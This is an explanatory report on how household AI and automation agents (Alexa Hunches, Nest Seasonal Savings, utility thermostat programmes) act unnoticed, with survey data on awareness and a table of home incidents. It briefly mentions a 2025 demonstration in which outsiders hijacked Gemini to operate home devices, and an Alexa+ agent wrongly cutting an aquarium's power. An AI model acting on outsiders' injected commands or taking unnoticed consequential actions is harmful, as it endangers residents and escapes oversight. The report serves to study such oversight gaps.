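# Overseeing AI agents whose actions in the home go unnoticed

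## What are these agents, and how do they act in a home?

A home agent is software that chooses and carries out actions on household devices or accounts without a new instruction each time. It may turn down the heating, switch off a lamp, start a vacuum cleaner or order more detergent. The equipment is ordinary and cheap. The Echo Dot smart speaker that Amazon (2026) put on sale in October for $99.99 is the first Echo Dot with a built-in hub, which connects it directly to lights, locks and thermostats. In the podcast interview *Daniel Rausch on How Alexa Was Rebuilt for the AI Era* (Automated, 2026), Rausch, the Amazon vice president in charge of the voice assistant Alexa, said customers had connected "way over half a billion" smart-home devices to it.

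Most of what this software does is trivial and welcome. Oversight becomes hard when an action goes unnoticed, meaning that no affected person becomes aware of it in time to correct it. For example, an action that left a bedroom cold all winter still counts as unnoticed if nobody affected works out the cause until April.

### Rules, learned behaviour and language models

The simplest software of this sort runs on automation rules, which are fixed instructions of the form "when this happens, do that", written by a person or an agent. Amazon calls these rules Routines. Amazon's *Set Your Home Temperature with a Routine* describes how to make one for a thermostat: the user picks an event under "When this happens" and then adds an action, such as setting a temperature. The software exercises no judgement when the rule fires, so a rule is a home agent only in a weak sense. It still raises the oversight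 problem, because one person writes it once and it can then run for years around guests, children and partners who never saw it written.

Some agents learn what to do from people's habits instead of following written instructions. A learning thermostat records when people turn the heat up and down, and after some days it follows a schedule based on those records. A written rule goes wrong in situations its writer didn't foresee, while a learned schedule goes wrong when people's needs differ from their past habits or when the sensors miss something.

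A language-model agent is a home agent whose choices come from a large language model (a system trained on text to predict the next words) that can call tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as "set this thermostat to 18°C". To call one, the model produces a structured request, which the surrounding software carries out. Home Assistant, an open-source home-automation system, gave models from Google and OpenAI this kind of control in June 2024. According to Home Assistant's *AI agents for the smart home*, the developers chose their smallest interface, which lets a model operate devices and look up their state but not create automations or administer the system. The user decides which devices the model can reach. Language-model agents can also control home devices through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting them to outside tools. Google Home is one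 of the systems that offer it.

The language model lets the agent act on vague requests. When Amazon presented its first language-model version of Alexa in 2023, one example was a person saying "Alexa, I'm cold", after which the heating goes up. No one had to write a rule for that sentence. But the language model also makes the agent less predictable. Rausch told Automated that the old Alexa was "a rules-based system" and that the new one is non-deterministic, with more than 70 models behind it. In a non-deterministic system, the same request in the same circumstances can produce different results, so one successful trial is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

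Real installations combine rules with language models. In an example from Home Assistant, a change of song on a speaker triggers an ordinary rule, which sends the player's state to a language model to check whether the song is country music. If the reply begins with "yes", the rule skips the track. A wrong answer affects only one song, but the same arrangement could be used to check whether anyone is home and control a boiler based on the answer. A model can also create a rule. Amazon's 2023 version of Alexa could turn a spoken sentence into a Routine that opens the blinds and makes coffee every day at eight. The model interprets the sentence only once, so if it misinterprets it, the faulty rule will run every morning without any model involved.

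Information an agent stores can affect what it does much later. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, defines an always-on agent by what it retains from earlier sessions, whether or not it runs continuously. It may retain preferences, login credentials, permissions and the conditions that trigger it to act unprompted. According to the survey, a stored preference can silently fill in the details of a later command, and a saved credential can keep granting access long after the user meant it to lapse. In a home, much of this depends on standing permission, which is consent given once that lets an agent act repeatedly without asking again.

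### One action, from sensor to cold bedroom

Two adults share a house with a single thermostat. One is the account holder, whose account controls the devices but who may not be the person affected by them. On a January morning, the account holder leaves for work at eight while the other adult is asleep upstairs after a night shift. By mid-morning the software has classified the house as empty and lowered the heat.

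The agent starts from sensor readings, none of which shows directly whether anyone is at home. In *Coming Soon* (2020), Amazon's Ben Grossman tells device makers that Alexa uses the times when customers speak to it and the times when they use connected devices, each of which reports its changes of state. Other systems also use motion detectors or a phone's location. Amazon is widening the range of inputs too. AWS, its cloud-computing arm, describes a platform named Omnisense that combines many sensors so that the current assistant, Alexa+, can learn the patterns of a home. In this house, nobody speaks, no switch changes and nothing moves in the hall after a quarter past eight.

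Then comes the inference. Silence fits an empty house, and it fits a house with a sleeper in it nearly as well. Some invented numbers show how little it proves. Suppose that on past weekday mornings the house was empty nine times in ten and held a sleeper the tenth time. Suppose also that an empty house gives an hour of silence 99% of the time, and a house with one sleeper 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the house is empty:

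(0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.92

An hour of readings has raised the estimate only from 90% to 92%, so almost all of the software's confidence comes from habit, and a night shift breaks that habit. Grossman names the inputs Alexa uses but gives no threshold for the confidence it needs before it acts.

The software now has to choose among doing nothing, asking someone and changing the temperature. In this house, the account holder made that choice months ago. Amazon's *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches* explains that the user opens the thermostat's settings in the Alexa app and switches on "Set sleep temperature", "Set away temperature" or both. If the account holder chose 18°C for sleep and 15°C for away, then by inferring "away" instead of "asleep", the software sets the thermostat three degrees too low for the person sleeping upstairs.

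To change the temperature without being asked, Alexa sends an instruction called SetTargetTemperature through the link that the thermostat's manufacturer has built to Amazon's cloud service. (With a hub in the speaker, a command can also travel inside the house.) Grossman (2020) explains in *Now Available* that Alexa uses the same instruction when a customer asks aloud for a new temperature. A command that began as an inference can therefore look just like a requested one when it reaches the thermostat, unless some part of the system also records where it came from.

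The thermostat's target drops to 15°C, the boiler stops, and the bedroom cools over the next few hours. The thermostat displays the new target and reports its new state to Amazon, and customers can manage a history of device status and use in Alexa's privacy settings, according to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Automatic Grouping?*. This history is less complete than an action log, which is the stored record of what an agent did, when, on what grounds and under which permission. An entry such as "15°C at 9:20" shows what happened and when, but not the grounds (an hour of silence) or the permission (a setting somebody switched on in November).

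At noon the sleeper wakes up cold and turns the thermostat back to 20°C. This is an override, a person's reversal of something the agent did. An audit, a systematic check of an agent's behaviour against what people permitted and expected it to do, would miss the mistake if it relied only on the log. The account holder permitted a lower temperature in an empty house, so a log entry reading "house empty, heat lowered" would look in order. Only evidence from outside the log, such as the override or what the sleeper says, shows that the house was occupied.

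### Alexa Hunches

The clearest commercial case of this design is Alexa's Hunches feature. At first it made suggestions and left the decision to the customer. In the example from Amazon's *Alexa now even smarter* (2018), a customer says good night, and Alexa replies that the living-room light is still on and offers to turn it off. From December 2020, customers could let Alexa act without asking whenever it inferred that they were away or asleep.

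Suggestions and automatic actions have different defaults. Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off* says that Hunches is on by default and treats automatic action as a further choice. Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* describes a separate set-up for it in the app. Someone in the household has therefore agreed to every automatic Hunch, but the procedure doesn't require everyone to agree.

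Press accounts of the change differ on which devices it covers. TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands* includes smart locks, while Tom's Guide's *Alexa now acts on 'Hunches' to adjust your smart home* limits the feature to lights, plugs and thermostats. Amazon's pages support Tom's Guide in that none of them mentions locks. The launch post by Grossman covers lights, plugs, switches, thermostats and the energy-saving mode of water heaters. The set-up page lists "Lights, Plugs & Switches, and Groups", and thermostats have their own page.

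Locks do appear in the 2018 announcement, among the devices Alexa could make suggestions about, and TechRadar's list may have come from there. Alexa continued only to make suggestions about locks. A feature Amazon announced in 2022 tells a driver, through a device in the car, that the house seems empty and the front door is unlocked, but the driver has to ask Alexa to lock it. Amazon promised that support for robot vacuums would arrive in early 2021, but the set-up page does not list them.

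Shopping follows the same pattern of suggestion and action. *Build a More Proactive and Intelligent Smart Home with Alexa* (Grossman, 2020) describes washing machines and coffee makers that report how much of their supplies they use, while Amazon keeps a running estimate of what is left. When supplies run low, Alexa notifies the customer or, if the customer has turned on "smart reordering", places the order. Alexa+, which runs on language models, can also use websites. In an example from Amazon (2025), it finds a repair service for a broken oven, logs in, arranges the visit and tells the customer when it has finished.

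In 2022 Amazon said that Alexa started more than 30% of smart-home interactions without the customer saying anything. In 2023 it put the share at 40%, but of "actions" rather than "interactions", which makes the increase hard to interpret. The 2022 figure includes Routines, so it counts a porch light that comes on at sunset because its owner set it to. It also includes Alexa Guard, a home-security feature that people switch on themselves. The share that comes from the software's own inferences must therefore be smaller, and Amazon has not said by how much.

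Amazon does not appear to have published a newer figure for the unprompted share. In its October 2026 announcement, it said that customers of the new Alexa talk to it two to three times more than before. If so, the unprompted share could have fallen while the number of unprompted actions grew.

### Why an action goes unnoticed

Some actions are imperceptible because the change is too small or too slow to feel, or happens where no one looks. A household may not notice that its water heater is in energy-saving mode until somebody wants a bath. Seasonal Savings, a programme on Google's Nest thermostats, makes small adjustments to the heating or cooling schedule.

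Other actions happen when everyone is out or asleep. This is the normal case with Hunches, which acts when it infers that they are, so nobody sees the action if the inference is right. If it is wrong, the person overlooked is most likely someone lying still in a quiet room, who is also the person least able to object.

People may also notice the effect without attributing it to the agent. The night worker who wakes up cold may blame the boiler, the weather or the partner who left at eight. Turning the thermostat up warms the house that afternoon but doesn't remove the cause, so the same thing can happen after the next night shift. Amazon evidently saw the risk of confusion. A thermostat may follow its own schedule as well as commands from Alexa, and Grossman tells manufacturers to update their apps so that customers know which is in control. Resideo, which makes Honeywell Home thermostats,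 updated its app to show when Hunches is running the device and to warn customers that a new schedule will turn Hunches off. This helps people who open the app, but someone standing at the thermostat may not have it.

These causes need different remedies. If an action goes unnoticed because the account holder is away, a message to their phone deals with that, provided they know who is at home. It doesn't help a resident who has no access to the account and thinks the boiler is broken.

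### Calm technology

Much of what customers pay for is an agent they don't have to notice, so better engineering alone will not remove the problem. Grossman sells automatic Hunches to device makers by telling them that customers will have "fewer things to think about". Amazon promises that Alexa+ "fades into the background" when nobody needs it, and says of the oven repair that "there's no need to supervise or intervene". An agent that asked before every change would leave customers with the work it was meant to save them.

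The ideal is older than any of these products. Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown, researchers at Xerox PARC in California, expected computers to spread from desks into the surrounding world. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996), they argued that this would require a new way of fitting machines into people's lives, which they called calm technology. Their key idea is the periphery, which they define as "what we are attuned to without attending to explicitly". A driver attends to the road, the radio and the passenger and ignores the engine, yet notices an unusual engine noise at once. In their account, calm technology moves easily between the periphery and the centre of attention.

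In the original ideal, a machine stays out of the way but gets noticed when something is wrong. The thermostat in the example does only the first. An engine makes its odd noise because of a physical fault, but a thermostat acting on a wrong estimate of who is at home has no such fault and sounds the same as always. Designers have to add any signal, and it is not obvious what a good one would be, since waking the night worker to check whether the house is empty would be worse than leaving the bedroom cold.

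## Do people notice what the system does?

Most of the direct evidence comes from thermostats, because they record every change of setting and utilities pay for large trials of devices that might save energy. A few researchers have also asked residents what they noticed. The thermostats studied used learned or programmed automation without a language model.

### Seasonal Savings

Nest's Seasonal Savings programme comes close to a deliberate test of whether people notice. Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* describes temperature changes of "just a fraction of a degree each day" that typically add up to about 2°F (1°C). Over three weeks, that is roughly a tenth of a degree Fahrenheit a day, so a resident would learn very little by comparing one evening with the next.

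The order of the changes also helps to hide them. In winter the software first lowers the night-time temperature, and it may create a night-time setting if the schedule has none. Next it adjusts the hours when the house is regularly empty, and last, by smaller amounts, the hours when people are up and at home. If somebody turns the heat back up, the software makes gentler changes from then on. The newest model also waits until the house has reached a new temperature before making another change, so a warm spell delays the next one.

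Google offers the feature on the thermostat and in the phone app, and it starts only after somebody selects "Enable". An icon appears while it is running, and the Nest app puts a gold ring around each temperature the feature has changed. But a household with several thermostats has to accept only once, and one person's choice applies to everyone in the home.

Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes an early trial with the company's own beta testers. On 106 of the 368 thermostats that completed the programme, people adjusted the temperature while the software was changing it. Half of the participants answered a survey a week after the trial ended. Of these, 9% found the new schedule less comfortable and 86% said they had felt in control the whole time. Neither figure shows whether they had noticed the changes, because someone who hadn't looked at the thermostat for three weeks could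 also feel in control.

*Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017), a later British study commissioned by Nest, has the same gap. It describes the feature as lowering temperatures overnight and at other times when the user is "deemed unlikely to notice". The 85% of eligible homes that accepted the feature used an estimated 4.5% less gas for heating. The study used data on heating schedules and boiler run times, which show that the changes took effect but not whether anyone knew about them.

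### What households in Oregon noticed

The fullest answers come from Energy Trust of Oregon's *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017). Energy Trust, which funds energy-saving programmes for utility customers, offered the Seasonal Savings feature in summer 2016 and the following winter, and hired outside evaluators to check the results.

Nobody can force a household to accept a feature, so the pilot used a randomised encouragement design, in which chance decides who gets the offer and each household then decides whether to take it. Comparing those who accepted with those who refused would mislead, because the two sorts of household may differ in other ways. The evaluators instead compared everyone assigned to the offer group with everyone in a control group, and then scaled the difference up:

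effect per household that accepted = (difference between the groups) / (share of the offer group that accepted)

If the offer group as a whole used 3% less heating and half of its members accepted, those who accepted saved 6%. The calculation assumes that the offer has no effect on people who turn it down.

In winter the offer group contained 9,144 thermostats and the control group 6,024. Technical checks removed 579 from the offer group, and users accepted the offer for 78% of the rest, which put 6,716 thermostats on the programme. Their heating ran 4.75% less, or about 28 hours less over the season. The summer round was smaller and saved almost nothing.

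Nest then emailed participants a link to a survey that the evaluators had written. Of the 245 who answered after the winter, 79% remembered enabling the feature. The others may have forgotten, or somebody else in the home may have enabled it without telling them, since Nest sent the survey to the main contact for each thermostat. Only the 194 who remembered got the remaining questions. Of these, 55% had noticed a change in the temperature at home, 58% had overridden some or all of the new settings, and a third found their homes less comfortable. The summer answers were similar. Of 121 people, 58% had noticed a change and 54% had overridden the settings.

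These results are poor for a feature built on the theory that small adjustments "are imperceptible to occupants", but many people were still unaware. Only about 106 of the 245 winter respondents (43%) both remembered the feature and noticed a change. People who had declined the offer remembered it no more clearly, and more than half of those among them who answered the survey did not recall opting out.

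All these shares are uncertain, because only about 5% of the participants contacted in winter replied, and 7% in summer. People who were annoyed by a cold bedroom or interested in thermostats had more reason to reply, so the true share who noticed may well be lower. The evaluators also didn't ask the control group about temperature changes, so they can't rule out that some people who reported noticing Seasonal Savings were remembering an ordinary cold week.

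### The Resideo pilot

Energy Trust of Oregon's *Resideo Thermostat Optimization Pilot Report* (2020) covers a similar service for Honeywell and ecobee thermostats. Customers who agreed to the service were randomly assigned to receive it or not. The service cut fuel use in homes with gas furnaces by 3.2%. The pilot did not survey customers, so the closest measure of how they felt is attrition. About 5% of households left in winter and 3.5% in summer, including those that moved or lost their connection. Roughly 40% of the departures were opt-outs, mostly because of discomfort, so only about 2% of households chose to leave in winter.

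Energy Trust's staff took the 5% figure as a sign that most homes had stayed acceptably comfortable, but the Resideo pilot's evaluators called the effect on comfort uncertain and recommended a survey. A low dropout rate is weak evidence of comfort, because people who dislike a setting can change it without leaving the programme. In the Nest pilot, fewer than 5% of participants dropped out too, yet a third of those who remembered the feature reported less comfort and more than half had overridden it.

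For the last six weeks of the summer, Resideo mistakenly delivered the service to the pilot's control homes as well. This was a rare chance to learn how many people notice changes that even the company didn't intend to make, but nobody surveyed the residents.

### Thermostats that respond to prices

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, tested larger and more abrupt changes. Most households in Ontario pay more for electricity at some hours than at others. A feature of ecobee's Eco+ software cools the house before the expensive hours, then raises the target temperature during them by 1 to 4°F, depending on a setting the customer chooses. In August 2019 ecobee invited 1,319 randomly chosen households to switch on Eco+ and left another 814 uninvited. The customers already owned their thermostats and did not know they were in an experiment.

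About 80% of the invited households enrolled, but many did not provide the electricity tariff details that the price feature needs, and it ran in about 367 homes. Invited households as a group ran their air conditioners 1.73 minutes less in each peak hour. The researchers scaled this figure as in Oregon. The invitation had raised use of the feature by about 24 percentage points, and dividing 1.73 by 0.24 gives a cut of a little over 7 minutes per hour in the homes that used it. Uninvited homes averaged 8.25 minutes of air conditioning per peak hour, so the researchers estimated a reduction of 88%.

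Blonz and colleagues estimated discomfort as the gap between the actual temperature and the household's usual setting for that hour, counting only hours when a sensor detected motion. At peak times the gap grew by 0.20 to 0.25°F on average. The increase fell on the third of households most often at home, whose homes were 0.5 to 0.6°F further from their preferred temperature between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. The other two-thirds showed no significant change, and Blonz and colleagues call the result a "win-win" for those households.

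They concede that the result is partly an artifact of the measure, which can't record discomfort in an empty house. It also can't record discomfort when nobody moves in front of a sensor, so the night worker asleep upstairs in the earlier example would count as comfortable at any temperature.

People rarely intervened. Across homes with and without the feature, somebody turned the temperature down during peak hours on about 5% of summer days. The share was above 6% on days hotter than 80°F (27°C) and 2.8% on days that stayed below 70°F (21°C). By the following January, only 76 of 1,151 enrolled households had turned the feature off by moving its setting to the lowest level, although another 100 had chosen that level at the start. Nearly half of the customers who changed the setting moved it up, towards more savings and less comfort.

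How rare overrides seem depends on what one counts. About 77% of the Ontario households overrode their thermostats at least once during the study. The Oregon figure of more than half also counts anyone who did so at least once, so the two studies' results are closer than they appear from "5%" and "58%".

### Contentment or unawareness?

Blonz and colleagues interpret the low override rate as a sign that customers are content to put up with slight discomfort to save 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. Another possible explanation is that people leave the setting alone because they don't know that software has changed it.

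Override records can't easily show which of the two readings is right, because both predict few overrides, with more on hot days. The researchers found that the gap between actual and preferred temperature climbs quickly in the minutes before somebody overrides. They argue that overriding must therefore be easy enough for people who are uncomfortable, and that the low rate is not just inertia. This is reasonable, but the data are from 2018, before anyone in the study had been invited to use the feature, so they show how people react to a hot room. People would presumably react the same way whether they blamed the software or the weather.

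The readings differ in what people should say when asked. If contentment explains the inaction, most of those who left the settings alone should know that the temperature changed and not mind. If unawareness explains it, most should report no change. The Oregon survey put both questions to the same people, and its published percentages imply roughly these counts for the winter:

| | Overrode some or all settings | Left settings alone |
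|---|---|---|
| Noticed a temperature change | 84 | 22 |
| Noticed no change | 30 | 58 |

In winter, 58 of the 80 people who left the settings alone, or nearly three-quarters, had noticed nothing. The other 22 had noticed a change and let it stand. Among everyone who noticed a change that season, 79% overrode it. In summer, about 61% of those who left the settings alone had noticed nothing.

With Seasonal Savings, then, more people left the settings alone because they hadn't noticed the change than because they knew about it and accepted it. The 58 weren't necessarily harmed. Some people fail to notice a change because it makes no difference to them, and a lower bill may make up for a slightly cooler house at night. The counts also don't prove that noticing a change leads people to override it. Discomfort can cause both, and someone who goes to the thermostat for another reason may discover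 the new setting there.

The 30 people who overrode the software without noticing any change make overrides harder to use in an audit. They changed the temperature, but as far as they knew, they were not correcting the software. Some may have changed it because they had visitors or had come in from the cold.

A cleaner test would be to tell a random half of households each time the software changes the temperature. Overrides should stay about the same if people are content and rise if they are unaware of the changes. Neither the Oregon pilot nor the Ontario experiment did this. The test would also have to allow for people who can't override, either because they have no access to the controls or because a utility has locked the thermostat, as happened to Xcel customers in Colorado in 2022.

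### Living with a learning thermostat

Small interview studies give less precise numbers but show more about how people find out what a system is doing. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought a Nest thermostat, and ten households also kept a diary for three weeks. The participants were fairly affluent and mostly good with technology, and in 18 of the 19 homes the person in charge of the thermostat was a man. These participants should be more likely than most people to keep track of what a thermostat is doing.

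Much of the trouble came from Auto-Away, which changes the temperature after about two hours without movement near the thermostat. When the room reached about 80°F, one man working at home "didn't know what was going on" until he checked the thermostat. He switched Auto-Away off but still walked past the thermostat once an hour for the next six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had been running all day in an empty house.

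The opposite error was common too. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed to start when everyone was out. One woman discovered this only after several days, during the hottest week.

When the software treats an occupied house as empty, somebody may feel the result within hours. Nobody is there to feel the opposite error, treating an empty house as occupied, but it shows up in the energy history or the bill. Yang and Newman expected people to notice most automatic changes only afterward, and to miss many of them entirely.

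People paid even less attention as time passed. Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014), in *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, went back to nine of the households 12 to 21 months after they installed the Nest and interviewed 15 people. Early on, many participants often checked the schedule and the energy history and corrected what they didn't like. By the follow-up, many could not remember when they had last looked, and only two said outright that they still paid attention in order to save energy.

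People in four of the nine households looked at their records at the researchers' request and found that the thermostat was not working as they had believed. One man had been setting it to "Away" when he left for the weekend, but had never checked the temperature for that mode. It was 80°F, lower than his usual daytime setting of 85°F for an empty house, so the air conditioning worked harder than it needed to during his weekends away. A couple with two thermostats believed that the devices adjusted themselves to the family's needs, then learned that one had no schedule.

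One participant said he had "faith" in the device because it was computerised and lit up when he put his hand near it. Another said it had "faded into the background". Amazon now advertises Alexa+ in nearly the same words. Yang and colleagues note that the participants would not have seen these problems without the interviews. The figure of four households out of nine comes from far too small a sample to give a general rate. But these participants were enthusiasts who had already spent weeks or months thinking about their thermostats for a study, so less interested owners probably know even less.

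### Automation complacency

Psychologists had seen a similar but much faster decline in attention in the laboratory two decades earlier. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The subjects did the tracking and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some subjects, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

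After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures efficiently however reliable the automation was. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later experiments and likewise found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

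An ordinary home meets those conditions. The automation does much the same thing every day, and the residents are cooking, working or asleep. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over from the laboratory, where the subjects knew about the automation and catching its failures was part of their task. A resident may not know that an agent exists, may have no display to check and may live with it for years. A lodger who ignores the heating isn't being complacent if they never agreed to monitor it. Still, if people assigned to catch failures lapse within 20 minutes, a designer can't count on residents to catch an agent's mistakes by watching it. Unlike the subjects in the simulator, however, residents can feel some failures in the room.

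Nearly all the home studies also questioned the person most likely to know what the system was doing. Energy Trust of Oregon surveyed the main contact for each thermostat, and Yang and Newman interviewed a second household member in only four homes. A partner who works from home may feel more of the temperature changes than the account holder but may not know what causes them.

The actions of language-model agents can be even harder for residents to notice. A cold room affects everyone in it, but a mistaken order may be visible only to whoever reads the account's messages. The thermostat studies don't show how often people would notice actions like that, and residents wouldn't feel the discomfort that alerted some of the studies' participants.

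## What has gone wrong in real homes?

People discovered nearly every failure on public record through a noticeable effect, such as a bedroom that went cold at night or a tray of burnt potatoes. The cases fall into four classes. In a malfunction, a device or the service behind it doesn't work as designed. In a wrong inference, the equipment works, but the software reaches a false conclusion about where people are or what they want. An authorised but unexpected action falls within a permission somebody gave but surprises a person it affects. In a demonstration, researchers deliberately cause a failure. In 2025, for example, a team showed that outsiders could make Google's Gemini assistant operate lights, windows and a boiler, and Google reported fixes.

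Incidents from real homes include these:

| Incident | Class | Homes affected | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostats turned up in Texas, June 2021 | Authorised but unexpected | Unknown | Hot bedrooms |
| Thermostats locked in Colorado, August 2022 | Authorised but unexpected | 22,000 | A message on the thermostat |
| Nest thermostats shut down, January 2016 | Malfunction | Unknown | Cold homes, dark displays |
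| June ovens heat up unasked, 2019 | Disputed: malfunction or accidental command | At least 3 | Burnt food, a phone notification |
| Eight Sleep beds stuck, October 2025 | Malfunction | Unknown | Discomfort in bed |
| Alexa+ cuts power to an aquarium, October 2025 | Wrong inference | 1 | Dead fish |
| Alexa+ turns on a light, January 2026 | Probably malfunction | 1, plus similar claims | The light |
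| Wyze locks open by themselves | Wrong inference (2), unexplained (1) | 3 | Lock records, a lamp |
| Alexa orders dollhouses, 2017 | Wrong inference, mostly unconfirmed | "A handful" | Complaints to a TV station |
| Operator buys eggs, February 2025 | Malfunction | 1 | A credit-card alert |
| OpenClaw floods a family with messages, 2026 | Malfunction | 1 | The messages |

Only the incidents with Alexa+, Operator and OpenClaw involve language-model agents. The rest involve simpler automation or remote control.

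### Thermostats

In June 2021, with temperatures in Texas in the high 90s (about 36°C), the state's grid operator asked residents to set their thermostats to 78°F (26°C). Some thermostats made the change without anyone in the house touching them. Mulder (2021) explains in a PolitiFact fact-check, *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, that this was demand response, in which a utility or contractor adjusts customers' thermostats remotely when electricity is short.

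One Houston family "woke up sweating" after a contractor, EnergyHub, raised their thermostat to 78°F. The thermostat had come with a home-security package and was enrolled in Smart Savers Texas, a programme EnergyHub runs. Customers who join enter a sweepstake for $5,000 towards their energy bills, and EnergyHub may raise their temperature by up to 4°F, two to ten times a summer.

EnergyHub said every customer signs up in the thermostat or security system's app, sees the terms and then gets emails about the application. Nobody could tell Mulder why this family didn't know. An installer or one member of the household may have tapped through the screens, so that only one person got the emails, but this is a guess.

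Mulder checked a claim by the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that power companies had changed customers' thermostats "without their permission", and rated it false. The rating is fair on the question of permission, but it leaves open how many customers knew what they had permitted. Chuck DeVore, a critic of the programmes whom Carlson had interviewed, made this point when he said that people do sign up but few read the small print.

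No one has published a count of the Texas homes adjusted that month, but enrolment gives a sense of the possible scale. San Antonio's utility had about 150,000 thermostats enrolled and 885,000 customers, while Austin's had enrolled about 33,000 of 478,000 households. Customers of both could override a change at the thermostat. San Antonio's utility also sent notifications to phones and thermostats beforehand and made announcements on local news, so a remote adjustment doesn't have to come as a surprise.

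In Colorado, customers also lost the ability to override their thermostats. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* reported that on 30 August 2022 the utility Xcel locked the thermostats of 22,000 customers for hours. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's house and found a message saying the temperature was locked because of an "energy emergency". The thermostat was set at 78 or 79°F. He had seen such messages before but had always been able to override them.

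Xcel's Emmett Romine answered that the programme is voluntary. Customers get $100 for joining and $25 a year in return for agreeing to give up some control. Romine blamed an unexpected outage in Pueblo combined with hot weather and heavy use of air conditioning, and said this was the first time in the programme's six years that the company had blocked overrides. That helps explain the anger, because customers were used to being able to override, and Talarico said he had no idea that a full lockout was possible.

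Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C) on social media, according to Denver7, which gives no explanation. The lock alone can't account for that, because an air conditioner set to 79°F keeps running in a hotter house. Perhaps the equipment in those homes couldn't keep up with the heat.

Xcel could state exactly how many thermostats were locked because it had locked them, but how many people noticed is much less certain. Denver7 found dozens of complaints online, which is well under 1% of 22,000, but most annoyed people never post anything, and somebody who was out all day could have missed the lockout. An anonymous commenter on Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their 'Smart' Thermostats*, who claimed to run similar schemes for another utility, wrote that customers "seldom notice" and wondered how many of Xcel's customers would have noticed without the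 message on the display.

In January 2016, some Nest thermostats failed because of a software bug, not a problem with permission. The bug, in an update sent out in December, drained the thermostats' batteries until they shut down and the heating stopped, in some homes in the middle of the night. Nest's co-founder Matt Rogers told the New York Times that the bug "didn't show up for about two weeks", according to AppleInsider's *Software bug shuts down Nest thermostats, turns off heating for unlucky customers*.

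Reports disagree about how many homes the Nest glitch affected. Fine Homebuilding's *Nest glitch leaves some cold* (2016) gives the number as unknown. Higginbotham (2016), in *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, writes of a "select few", while Digital Trends reports that "many users" woke up in chilly homes. Nest gave a figure of 99.5%, which AppleInsider took to be the share of customers back online and Digital Trends took to be the share of affected customers for whom the fix worked. AppleInsider's reading would mean that one customer in 200 was still offline, but under Digital Trends' reading the figure doesn't indicate how many homes lost heat.

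Google's release notes for the thermostat are no more informative. Google listed only "Bug fixes" for 11 January 2016, and for 21 January it promised better performance from devices that "respond slowly or become unresponsive". An owner who read both entries would not have learned that the heating could fail.

People at home discovered the fault by waking up cold or seeing a dark display. In an empty second home, nobody would notice it, and the New York Times warned that pipes there could freeze and burst. IBTimes UK's *Nest not working* includes a complaint from an owner who relied on a Nest to protect the pipes of a house 450 miles away.

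### Ovens, beds and an aquarium

Owners of the June oven can preheat it from a phone. In 2019, several found that their ovens had heated up when, as far as they knew, nobody had turned them on. In the first documented case, in May, an owner roasted potatoes at about five in the afternoon and forgot them in the oven, according to The Verge's report, reproduced by CodeProject. At 1:20 a.m. the oven turned itself on and ran at 425°F (218°C) for four hours and 32 minutes. The owner wrote that without the potatoes, "I may have not realized it had turned on in the night". In July, another owner woke at 6:30 a.m. to a phone notification that the oven had reached 400°F.

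A reporter who owned a June oven learned of the accidental preheating from a Facebook group for June owners and covered it in The Spoon's *June to release software update to prevent accidental oven preheating*. None of the affected owners reported a fire. June later described them as "the few June owners who have experienced accidental preheat".

June's chief executive, Matt Van Horn, blamed the incidents on user error. He suggested that people had accidentally tapped a button or triggered an Alexa command, according to Engadget's *June promises to fix smart ovens that are preheating accidentally* (2019). If the oven or its online service started the heating instead, it was a malfunction. The owners couldn't tell which had happened, since a person asleep upstairs can't know what a phone or smart speaker sent.

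Neither of June's two planned fixes would reliably have prevented the burnt potatoes. The first, due in September, let owners disable remote preheating but left it on by default, and an owner unaware of the problem would have had no reason to change the setting. The second, planned for January 2020, would use the camera inside the oven to turn off the heat after a while if there was no food. But in the May case the oven had food in it, which could have caught fire.

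Eight Sleep sells mattress covers that heat and cool the sleeper, and some models come with a base that raises the head. Their temperature control reportedly depends on a learned model that runs in Amazon's cloud. Part of that cloud failed at about 3 a.m. Eastern time on 20 October 2025. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds* reports that some owners were left with the heat on high and others were left sitting upright, and that one woman had to unplug her bed.

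The accounts differ on what the beds did. 404 Media describes heat turned all the way up. *Incident 1243* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, reports that the beds were stuck at their previous settings and that some users complained of overheating. Both may describe the same experience, because a setting that feels pleasant at bedtime can be too hot at four in the morning if the bed can't reach the software that would have lowered it.

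Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised the same day to "some of our users" without giving a number. BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reported that the company began shipping an "outage mode" on the Tuesday, a day after the failure, and WDEF's *Amazon Web Services Outage Causes Smart Beds To Overheat And Malfunction* adds that it restored every bed to full function. Few failures get so quick a response, but this one woke paying customers all at once and had an obvious cause that was already in the news.

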